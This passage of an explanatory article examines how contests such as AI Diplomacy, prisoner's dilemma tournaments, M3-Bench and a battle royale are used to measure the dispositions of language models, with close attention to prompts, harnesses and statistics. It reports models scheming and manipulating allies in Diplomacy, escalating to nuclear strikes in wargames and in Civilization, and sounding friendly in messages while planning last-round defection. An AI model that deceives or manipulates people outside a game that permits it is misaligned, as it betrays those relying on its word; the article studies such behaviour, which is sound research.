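# Measuring the personality and values of language models through open-ended contests

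## What a contest between language models can measure

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Over the past few years, researchers and hobbyists have had them compete in board games, war games, simulated businesses and simulated societies, and many report that the models differ in character as well as in skill. Open-ended contests like these have many possible strategies and no single correct answer. They usually last many turns and often let the players talk freely.

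A well-known example is *AI Diplomacy*, a series of matches that the newsletter and software company Every launched in June 2025. Diplomacy is a board game about the great powers of Europe in 1901. Seven players negotiate, openly or in private, then write secret orders that all take effect together. The first player to own 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. The game uses no dice. A lone unit cannot dislodge another of equal strength, so a player who wants to advance usually needs support from another player it may later have to attack. Every filled the seven seats with language models from a pool of 18. Alex Duffy, who built the project, wrote that OpenAI's model o3 would "scheme and manipulate" the others, while Anthropic's Claude often chose "peace over victory".

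How o3 and Claude played may reflect the models themselves or the game of Diplomacy. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025), a newsletter from the same week that covers dozens of games, has some evidence for both. The Claude models kept to peace even when it meant certain defeat, which looks like a trait of the models. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, changed its personality with the country it played, which looks like an effect of its position in the game. In *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, Lacort and Alfaro suspected that the personalities came from the spectators. They called the matches a Rorschach test, in which people see loyalty and betrayal where there is only optimisation. Their objection to those words is reasonable, but if one model attacks its allies twice as often as another, the difference still needs an explanation.

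### Models, prompts and harnesses

A language model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Software draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing and then train it further to act as an assistant.

Because a language model samples each word at random, it can answer the same question differently on two runs. (A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words.) Small differences compound in a long game. For example, one rude message in the first year can drive away a player's only ally. A single match is therefore almost no evidence about character. A model that betrays an ally in 30% of its games will still get through five games in a row without a betrayal about one time in six.

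A model's behavior in a contest depends heavily on its system prompt, the text that whoever runs the model places ahead of everything else it reads to set its role and task. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), the academic account of the Diplomacy project, includes the standard system prompt for each country. The prompt gives the goal as "world domination" and tells the model to expand aggressively and avoid passive moves, so a model that tries to conquer Europe is following its instructions.

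A model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, carries out what it writes as actions and shows it the results. In a game, the harness does this, using software and prompts to show the model the state of play, pass on its messages and carry out its moves. A poor harness can make any model look stupid. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, Duffy (2025) recalls that the team first described the map in long tables of territories, units and possible moves, and the models responded with random and often illegal actions. The team then rewrote everything as plain summaries. It also gave each model a private diary and a score for every rival, from -2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally, which the model could update each turn. Some of what a spectator takes for a model's character, such as its grudges, depends on memory the designers added.

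### Disposition, personality, values and ability

A disposition is the probability that a model behaves in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. For example, a model might attack a weaker neighbour in 40% of its chances to do so. A model's personality is its set of dispositions, so far as they are stable and differ from those of other models. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean only patterns in a model's answers to questionnaires, with no suggestion of enduring traits. A model's expressed values are what it favours in its choices when doing so means giving up something else. None of these terms implies anything about inner experience. Ability, by contrast, is how well the model can do what the situation demands, such as reading the board, planning ahead and writing a legal order.

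A model that plays a whole game of Diplomacy without attacking anyone may be peaceable, incompetent, or obeying a prompt that told it to defend, and the record of moves could look the same in all three cases. The software that runs the game can also make an incompetent model look peaceable. When a model fails to answer within 30 seconds or writes an order that the game cannot accept, Duffy and colleagues' software tries again, then defaults to holding still and sending no messages. In their benchmark, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders.

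Changing the prompt helped to narrow down why one model played passively. Mistral-Small, a small model from the French company Mistral, gave hold orders 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote its instructions in three increasingly warlike versions, the last of which described its units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of holds fell to 24.1%. A firm attachment to peace would probably not have weakened so easily, though a mild default towards caution might have. The researchers guessed that the models had been trained on too little writing about Diplomacy strategy, which would make the passivity a matter of ability.

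A model's behavior reflects a value rather than a habit if the model keeps to it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Every reports that Claude's peacefulness led to certain defeat, which makes it more interesting than peacefulness where attacking would have gained nothing. Even then, somebody has to check that the model could see a winning attack and declined it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

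The simplest contest in use is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect, and score points as follows:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A scores more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 points instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B. So two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

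In a one-shot game, a player who cares only about its own points has no reason to cooperate. In a repeated game it may have one, because the other player can respond to its earlier choices. For example, an opponent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against this opponent, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperation in a repeated game can therefore be self-interested, so it is weaker evidence about a model's values than cooperation in a one-shot game, where cooperating always earns fewer points than defecting.

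The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players gain by cooperating but each can also gain at the other's expense. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. The way the organisers pick a winner can turn a mixed-motive game into a zero-sum one. In the ten rounds above, the constant defector finishes with 14 points and tit-for-tat with 9. If the prize goes to whoever beats the opponent, winning 14 to 9 is better than drawing 30 to 30 through mutual cooperation. A model may therefore defect simply because that is how to win under the rule.

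Diplomacy mixes the two. The number of supply centres is fixed, so the seven players cannot all gain, but any two of them can gain together at the expense of a third. In a variant called *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), players collect welfare points over a set number of years, and each player's result is its total. There is no single winner, and a player can raise its own welfare without lowering anyone else's. A model that avoids war may therefore be playing well in the variant, whereas in the original game it gives up its chance of winning.

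### Five kinds of contest

A choice can reveal a preference only if the player had another option, understood it and was able to take it. The contests now in use fall into roughly five kinds, which differ a good deal in how well they meet that condition.

In small matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the player picks one of a few options from a table of payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of this kind between classic strategies and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and reported distinctive "strategic fingerprints" for the companies' models. These games give the model very little freedom, but a legal move takes no skill, and the researcher knows the exact payoff of each choice. Their weakness is that the wording of the prompt strongly affects play, because the model has nothing else to go on. *Collaboration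 and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tried several prompts in a pilot study and kept the one that gave the most consistent play for its tournament. That is sensible, but it means that the published results probably understate how much the models' behaviour changes with the phrasing.

Negotiation board games, with Diplomacy as the main example, let players decide whom to approach, what to promise and whom to attack. However, the rules make winning every player's goal, so ambition is partly built in and players can freely choose only the means.

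Hidden-role games, such as Werewolf and Avalon, secretly assign some players to a team of traitors, whom the rest must find by talking. Duffy and colleagues cite AvalonBench, a 2023 test based on Avalon, as an existing test of deception and negotiation. A traitor in such a game has to lie, so its lies are permitted deception, meaning lying or bluffing that the rules allow or require. A convincing lie is mostly evidence of skill, because the player can choose among many ways to deceive but has almost no choice about whether to do so.

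War and empire simulations tend to have the longest menus of actions. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes one in which two models lead fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. Each model publicly signals an intention, then chooses an action that may be quite different. The menu had eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever used one, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Because the models had these options, their refusal to use them means something, but it is harder to tell what. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) repeated the labels "calculating hawk", "Jekyll and Hyde" and "madman" for the three models, but warned that the scenarios were extreme, with regimes often facing a first strike or annihilation. *Where Does AI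 Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports another wargame between two AI-led nuclear powers and answers its title question with "We Don't Know".

A model that starts with many options can also lose them during play. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by a developer who builds AI for governments, recounts a match in the computer game Civilization in which an agent, about to lose to France's growing cultural influence, destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons on turn 305. The attack looks ruthless without the context that the agent had already tried its other countermeasures and that the tools it had built for them had failed. The most restrictive case is PERIL, a game modelled on Risk that Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) designed for their experiment in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* The model never chooses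 a move in PERIL. It sets priorities before the game, such as how strongly to favour attacks on the leading player, and software then draws the moves at random, weighted by those priorities.

Simulated businesses and societies give models the most freedom. A model may run a shop and set its own prices, or share a chat room with other agents for months. In the AI Village, described in Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*, the British non-profit Sage gives the agents, of which there were eleven at the time, only tasks and goals. Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, says that the project looks at what models choose to do in open-ended settings, "or their proclivities". The drawback is that no two models face the same situation for long. The Decoder's *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other* reports that the start-up Arcada Labs gave five models the same system prompt and an account each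 on the social network X. Soon the agent running on GPT 5.2 focused on animal behaviour, and the one running on Grok 4.1 Fast on space travel and Elon Musk. Each model had only one account, and each agent reviewed its own audience figures every hour, so an early post that happened to do well could have shaped what an agent posted for weeks.

### From play to trait

Contests became popular partly because fixed tests, which have set questions and known answers, were becoming less useful. These tests measure knowledge well, but by mid-2025 the leading models routinely passed many of them, and the AI platform Hugging Face had taken down its popular leaderboard. Duffy also points out that developers train towards whatever people measure, and that if a model succeeds one time in ten, they can train the next one on the successes. Diplomacy is harder to memorise than the prisoner's dilemma, because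 the other six players keep changing the problem, while the prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games.

Another weakness of questionnaires is that they record what a model writes about itself, and the answers may depend on how the items are worded. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) sets the standard that a profile reflecting a real trait should reappear across different items, framings and tasks. This standard applies equally well to games. Watching a model play may give more direct evidence. Licato and colleagues quote a letter of advice, more than 300 years old, whose writer claims that an hour of watching a person "Game" teaches more about their disposition than seven years of conversation.

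*A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) applies that advice to language models. Liang, who works for the model marketplace OpenRouter, had eleven models play 30 games of battle royale, in which the last survivor wins. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept telling the other models where it was and proposing that they team up. Liang concludes that Grok is the model to pick for winning a battle royale, but that people would want Claude in most of the places where they are about to put these systems.

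The inference from behaviour in a contest to a trait has two premises. The first is that model A shows behaviour b in situation s with probability P(b | A, s), which is estimated from the games played and is only as good as their number allows. The second is that this probability is higher than P(b | B, s), the probability for a rival model B in the same seat. The conclusion is that A has a trait that will show elsewhere, so that P(b | A, t) is also higher than P(b | B, t) in some other situation t, perhaps one with no game in it. Because both premises are about s, no number of extra games in s can establish the conclusion about t. Only tests in several different situations can support it.

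The second premise is hard to satisfy. Duffy and colleagues always had the model under test play France against six copies of the same small model, for 20 games. Each tested model therefore started with the same country and opponents, but the games soon diverge, and by the tenth year two models may face very different boards. For some experiments, the team therefore replayed a single phase from an identical position between 30 and 120 times. Results against fixed opponents may also hold only against those opponents. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was aggressive toward a weak neighbour in one of their games and submissive toward o3 in another.

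Even when models receive the same prompt, differences in their behavior may reflect how closely they follow it rather than their personality or values. If the prompt tells them to expand aggressively, the more obedient model will look more ambitious. Softmax runs a version of Diplomacy in which the model stays the same but the prompts differ, with Claude playing all seven countries. This is a form of self-play, in which copies of one model face each other, as opposed to cross-play between different models. Any differences in how the seven countries behave must come from the prompts, the positions on the map or chance.

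Estimates of how much the prompt contributes vary widely. *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which models judge one another's responses, combined five models with five prompts, one neutral and the others setting characters such as "utilitarian" or "corporate". The prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. Licato and colleagues found that a described persona on its own hardly changed the priorities that models set in PERIL. A persona shows more easily in prose than in a list of numerical weights, which may explain the disagreement. The 79% also depends on how different the chosen characters were, and more similar ones would have left the models a larger share. The remaining 21% still reflects differences between models given the same prompts. Models also differed in the much simpler setting of *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), where three models used different strategies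 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma despite having the same environment and task framing.

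## How play is turned into a score

To score a model on a trait such as cooperativeness, a researcher picks its opponents, runs the same game many times, saves every move and message, sorts them into categories such as "cooperated" or "made a promise", and averages the results. Each of these steps can change the score even if the model's behavior doesn't change. Suppose a model plays tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, it cooperates 100% of the time with an opponent that always cooperates and 10% of the time with one that always defects. A researcher who uses one opponent of each kind will report a cooperation rate of 55%. With three defectors for every cooperator, the rate is 32.5%.

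### Choosing the opponents

Scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat follow the same rule against every model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used several of them, alongside self-play and cross-play, in a study of 25 models and 38 games. The options were labelled with arbitrary letters so that a model could not pick the nicer-sounding word. An opponent that always cooperates is a good test of exploitation because it never retaliates, so a model that keeps cooperating gives up points in every round. But these scripts do not bargain or flatter, and tit-for-tat is so well known that a model may recognise it and give the textbook reply.

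In self-play the two sides are equally able, so a difference in ability can't explain the result. But the model also faces the partner most likely to reason as it does. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models of different sizes against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models cooperated 100% of the time with their own copies and with one another. They defected against the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter model that mostly defects, so self-play alone would have made them look like unconditional cooperators.

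Testing every model against the same weak opponent keeps the level of opposition constant. Duffy and colleagues did this in Diplomacy, using six copies of one small model. However, weak players leave borders open and accept bad deals, so a model that holds back only when reprisals are likely may look very aggressive against them.

Most people picture a contest between rivals of similar strength, as in *Agent Island* (2026). Each game has seven players, drawn at random from a pool of models and given anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they confer privately, make speeches and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two. The random draw evens out the luck of who meets whom, and the anonymous names stop players from reacting to a famous one. The results are used to calculate a Plackett–Luce rating, which gives each model a strength. A model's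 predicted chance of finishing first is its strength divided by the total for everyone in the game, so a model twice as strong as each of its six opponents would have a 2/8, or 25%, chance. The rating measures success against this particular pool, but not whether a model won by keeping its word or by breaking it, so a trait score also needs the record of play.

### M3-Bench: moves, reasoning and messages

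*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most elaborate attempt to score that record. It uses 24 mixed-motive games in four levels of six: one-shot games for two players, repeated games for two, group dilemmas such as sharing a fishery, and games with hidden information such as Werewolf and poker. Eleven models played 50 games against each type of opponent, both with and without messages. The opponents included tit-for-tat, a constant defector and a player that moved at random. Fifty people hired through a crowdsourcing platform also played all 24 games.

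Simple rules score the moves. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, software calculates six rates: cooperation, retaliation, forgiveness, defection in the last two rounds, switching between options, and the share of the achievable payoff that the player earned. It puts each on a scale from 0 to 1, reverses the ones the designers regard as bad, and takes the average. Retaliation counts in a player's favour, so a model that never retaliated would lose marks. The auction game deducts marks for collusion and awards them for a stable cartel. A high score for moves therefore reflects how well a model played by the designers' standards more than it reflects any one trait.

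Even for a simple label like forgiveness, the score depends on the definition. Affonso defines forgiveness as the chance that a model cooperates right after its opponent has defected. Xie and colleagues count cooperation as forgiveness only after the opponent has defected and then returned to cooperation. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, scores 0% under the first definition and 100% under the second.

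For the reasoning score, each model writes a private explanation of up to 120 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) with every move. An LLM judge (a language model that labels the text of other models) then rates the explanation from 0 to 1 on eight qualities, including prosocial intent, self-interest, planning and intent to deceive. The judge rates each explanation five times, and the software keeps the median. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the eleven contestants, but the researchers found no significant favouritism. They also report that its ratings agreed well with those of three human experts.

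A more serious problem is that the prompt tells the model to maximise its own total payoff and explain why its move does so. The judge then looks for self-interest in that explanation, so a model that follows these instructions closely will sound more selfish than one that ignores them. The researchers treat the score as a measure of stated reasoning, which may differ from whatever produced the move.

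The judge also gives every message one of 15 labels, such as promise, threat, concession or misdirection, and rates its clarity, credibility, persuasiveness and agreement with the speaker's moves. So each model ends up with three scores per game, which often disagree:

| | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: moves / reasoning / messages | Kuhn poker: moves / reasoning / messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 / 91 / 90 | 85 / 83 / 78 |
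| GPT-5 pro | 94 / 96 / 79 | 88 / 92 / 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 92 / 97 / 72 | 85 / 94 / 50 |
| Humans | 86 / 82 / 89 | 72 / 70 / 68 |

Xie and colleagues call the pattern in the middle two rows "overthink-undercommunicate". Models built for long reasoning explained their moves very well in private but wrote much weaker messages. Because the scores mostly rate quality, this gap may only mean that a model reasons better than it communicates, not that it is hypocritical. In poker, it is not even clear what a good message would be, since telling the other player anything useful costs money.

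The gap also depends on settings. The benchmark lists Gemini-3 Pro and Gemini-3 Deep Think as two contestants, but its table of identifiers gives the same underlying model for both, with extended thinking switched on for Deep Think. In poker, Pro scored 74 for messages and Deep Think scored 58. The researchers conclude that people are more consistent across the three scores than the models are. That holds for poker, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma Claude Opus 4.5 was more consistent than the humans. The standard deviation across the three scores was 1.2 points for Claude and 2.9 for the humans.

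Disagreement between a model's moves, messages and private explanations is more informative when it occurs within a single game. In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.1, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. Its messages stayed friendly almost throughout, but the judge's rating for self-interest in its private explanations rose from 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Someone who had seen only the first nine moves would have called it a cooperator. However, its prompt specified when the game would end and instructed it to maximise its own payoff, which defecting in the last round does.

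As an optional last step, the benchmark turns the three sets of scores into a profile based on the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality in psychology. Each trait gets one score from moves, one from reasoning and one from messages, and each score is a weighted average of several indicators. The indicators for agreeableness include generous moves, explanations that mention fairness, and apologies. Those for conscientiousness include kept promises and steady play. The number of messages counts toward extraversion, varied strategies toward openness, and abrupt changes after a loss toward neuroticism.

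One habit can affect the scores for several traits. A model that changes its strategy after losing a round could score higher on openness and neuroticism and lower on conscientiousness because of the same few moves. A long-winded model will look extraverted. The Big Five came from studying which descriptions of people tend to go together, but here the designers decided in advance which behaviours belong to which trait. Xie and colleagues accept that the portrait is a way to organise the evidence, not a validated personality measurement.

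### A worked example: the OpenRouter battle royale

Liang's battle royale, published in June 2026, is scored much more simply, since its main result is a count of wins. The eleven models fought every game on the same map with guns, grenades and cars, while a shrinking safe zone forced them together. They were identified to one another only by letters. First place earned 10 points and each kill earned 5.

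Grok 4.1 Fast's 43% comes from 13 wins in 30 games, and its true chance of winning such a game could be quite a bit higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for it, from the share of wins p, the number of games n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.433 and n = 30, the terms before the ± sign add up to 0.497, the term after it is 0.189, and the divisor is 1.128. The interval therefore runs from (0.497 − 0.189)/1.128 to (0.497 + 0.189)/1.128, or roughly 27% to 61%. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The better-known formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For a model with 30 losses and no wins, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model could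 never win.

| Model | Wins in 30 games | 95% Wilson interval | Kills | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13 | 27–61% | 30 | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 7–34% | 22 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 3–26% | 26 | 9.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 2 | 2–21% | 38 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 0–11% | 16 | 4.8 |

An average player would win one game in 11, or 9%, so Grok was clearly better than average. Its lead over Sonnet is less certain. Grok won 13 games and Sonnet won 5, and two equally good players would split 18 wins at least that unevenly about one time in ten.

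The results at the bottom of the table are even weaker evidence. Three models won nothing, and Liang points out that they cost $57 between them. But each of eleven equally good players would have a (10/11)³⁰, or about 6%, chance of winning none of the 30 games, and Grok's success left fewer wins for the others. If the other ten had been equally good and had shared the remaining 16 wins by luck (one game was a draw), about two of them would be expected to win none, so three is hardly surprising.

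The games also produced evidence about style. Sonnet, the model that most often sought truces, proposed teaming up four times in the first 50 turns of game 8 and told everyone where a sniper was, but nobody answered. Liang calls this an "alignment tax", meaning the performance lost by training a model to be helpful and careful, and cites Sonnet's seven games without a kill and its eight deaths outside the safe zone. The deaths outside the zone do not support the point, since Grok had 15, more than any other model, perhaps because it often survived until the zone was tiny. Sonnet also won more games than any model except Grok, so any alignment tax was not severe.

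GPT 5.4 killed the most opponents, 38, but won only twice. It still came second on points because two kills were worth as much as a victory. Liang writes that if only kills counted, GPT 5.4 would have come first and Grok would have dropped to the middle, but Grok's 30 kills would have put it second. Many kills are weak evidence of a violent disposition when each is worth 5 points.

Liang ran the experiment in their first week at OpenRouter, and the article ends by inviting readers to try the service. OpenRouter sells access to many models, so it benefits if readers believe that models differ in ways the usual rankings miss. This is a reason to be careful with the article's interpretation of the counts, though not to doubt the counts themselves, since anyone can replay the games. Liang also left out the most expensive models of the time and calls 30 games "the floor of what's useful".

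### What counts as one observation

Each battle royale lasted up to about 150 turns, so the experiment produced tens of thousands of decisions. Decisions within a match are not independent, as the Wilson formula assumes observations to be, because a model that picks up a rifle on turn 10 will probably still be shooting on turn 60. Treating every decision as a separate observation would therefore wrongly shrink the error bars to almost nothing.

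Statisticians use a standard correction that treats N decisions from games of m decisions each as carrying about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent decisions, where ρ is the correlation between any two decisions in the same game. Thirty games of 1,000 decisions each produce 30,000 decisions, but with a modest correlation of 0.1, they carry only about as much information as 300 independent ones. If the first move determined all the others, they would carry as much as 30, the number of games.

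The same problem arises in ordinary tests of language models when several questions share a passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large once it allowed for these groups. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles groups by resampling them whole. For a contest, this means repeatedly drawing a set of complete games at random from the record, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varies from set to set. The library also corrects for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, two or three of the 55 pairs among eleven identical models would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold.

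Small samples also make error bars less reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, which rules them out for most contests. The Wilson interval works better for small samples but still assumes that the data points are independent. Affonso recorded 826,990 decisions but gives the sample size for each model's cooperation rate as between 56 and 616 games. Games are the better unit to count because decisions within the same game can depend on one another.

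Several copies of a model in one game do not count as several observations either. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a Qwen3 model spend 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Before and after the discussion, each copy filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire unrelated to budgets. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had the same briefing but no discussion. The effect is small but appeared with two different budgets.

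Talking with others may not be the main cause of the extra shift. Copies that wrote alone for the same number of steps showed about three quarters of it, and the remaining difference could be chance. An average shift also does not prove that the copies became more alike, since each could have drifted separately. The better argument for counting the whole conversation as one observation is that the eight copies read and answered one another. For the same reason, a single run of a thousand-agent society is one observation, and *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) repeats its simulated forum 30 times.

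A single decision can be the right unit when each decision is independent of earlier ones. This is true of one-shot games if the model remembers nothing between them. It is also true of the experiments in which Duffy and colleagues replayed one phase of Diplomacy from the same position, though the result applies only to that position.

Sometimes even separate games can't be treated as independent observations. In the battle royale, each model kept two files from one game to the next, one describing its persona and one with notes on the game. Within a few games, Grok began running opponents over with a car, wrote the tactic into its persona file and used it from then on. Its later wins partly reflect that early discovery, so the 30 games form a single learning history, and the interval of 27% to 61% is probably too narrow. Measuring how reliably Grok develops this style of play would require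 many series of 30 games, each starting with empty files.

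## Cooperativeness

A player is cooperative, in the sense that a contest can measure, if it tends to choose the option that is best for the players together even when another option would earn it more points in that round. Players may do this for different reasons. An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever its partner does. A reciprocator cooperates with partners who cooperate and stops cooperating with those who defect. A strategic cooperator cooperates only while doing so earns it more points overall, so it stops once its partner can no longer retaliate. In ten rounds against tit-for-tat, all three would cooperate for the first nine, so cooperation rates from those rounds would not distinguish them.

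Two conditional rates help distinguish between types of player. P(C | C) is the probability that a player cooperates when its partner cooperated in the previous round, and P(C | D) is the probability that it cooperates when its partner defected. An unconditional cooperator scores 100% on both, a perfect reciprocator scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a constant defector scores 0% on both. A strategic cooperator has almost the same rates as a reciprocator, and their behavior differs only in a round that both players know to be the last.

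### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose two players who want only points know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. Both will defect in round ten, because there is no later round in which to punish or reward them. They can work this out in advance, so they know that nothing they do in round nine will change round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

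*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short proof for a related game, in which a donor decides each round whether to give up c of its own payoff to help someone else. The donor's total from round t onwards is its payoff now, −c or 0, plus its expected payoff from round t + 1 onwards. If everyone will defect from round t + 1 whatever happens now, the expected later payoff is the same for both choices, so not helping is better because 0 is greater than −c.

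The argument fails if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose the chance of another round is always δ, and the partner cooperates until the first defection, then defects in every later round. With the payoffs used earlier, always cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ) on average, while defecting from the start earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A purely selfish player can therefore cooperate if the game is likely to continue.

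Backward induction is a fair standard for judging a model's play only if the prompt gives the number of rounds. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) applied it to a 15-round game whose length the models did not know. The second version withdraws the comparison and reports the models' cooperation rate, which stayed at around 89% to 95% through round 15, only as a description of their behaviour.

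### Affonso's ten dilemmas

Affonso's April 2026 study, which gives the number of rounds, measures cooperation in ten of its 38 games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and three are public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. The others involve a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of the players go. The standard prompt consists of the rules, the history of play and a request for a choice, so a model has to choose its own goal.

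The average over these games is a slightly odd measure, because the best-coordinated pair would not choose "cooperate" every time. In the harshest version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate earn 3 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 7 and the cooperator earns 0. Two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would earn from mutual cooperation.

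Cooperation rates among the 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination and strategic depth. Scores for coordination, where players gain by matching each other's choices, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 6% of the average. Scores for strategic depth, which covers games of reasoning several steps ahead, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 11% of the average. In bargaining games where models played each other, they demanded between 32% and 51% of the pot. These demands were unrelated to their cooperation rates, so the cooperation score measures something narrower than general niceness.

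| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
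| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

None of the 25 models cooperated unconditionally. Ministral 14B, a small Mistral model, had the highest rate of cooperation after a defection, at 24%. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model overall, almost always answered a defection with a defection.

Affonso sorts the models into types by how often they cooperate after cooperation and after a defection. The "strict reciprocators" include the Claude models. The "grudge-holders", mainly the Gemini 3 family, return cooperation but almost never cooperate after a defection. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are unconditional defectors. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fits none of these types, since it cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which makes no strategic sense.

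Affonso's threshold for separating reciprocators from grudge-holders, 3% cooperation after a partner's defection, is hard to defend. The study lists GPT-4.1 as a reciprocator, although its rate of 1.5% should make it a grudge-holder. The threshold also separates Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated in 5 of 181 such rounds, from Claude Opus 4.5, which cooperated in 7 of 172. Even tit-for-tat would count as a grudge-holder, because it always defects after a defection. Detecting a real grudge requires a measure like that of Xie and colleagues, which is based on behavior after the partner has gone back to cooperating.

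### Large models and small ones

Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for one of OpenAI's smallest models to 71.5% for Anthropic's largest. Affonso describes this as a 48-fold divergence and calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but the two models also differ in size. Among the nine flagship models, the lowest rate was 23.0%, for GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.4 reached 48.4%. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a rate of about 39% with or without extended thinking, lower than GPT-4o Mini (50.3%) or Gemini 3 Flash (56.8%).

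The developer still matters: Anthropic's flagships averaged 70%, Google's 46% and OpenAI's 42%, while their smaller models averaged 40%, 30% and 22%, respectively. Across the 20 models from these three companies, the developer and whether the model is a flagship account for similar shares of the variance in the published rates, about 36% and 38%.

The two groups also faced different opponents. The 16 smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies, with five games for each combination. The nine flagships played only the scripts, once each. Since most of these models reciprocate, the company they keep affects their scores. Claude Opus 4.6's partner had just cooperated in 72% of the rounds that Affonso used for the conditional rates, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5's had done so in only 50%. Haiku cooperated in 68.5% of rounds after cooperation and 5.1% after defection.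 With partners as cooperative as those of Opus, the same habits would have given it a rate of

0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

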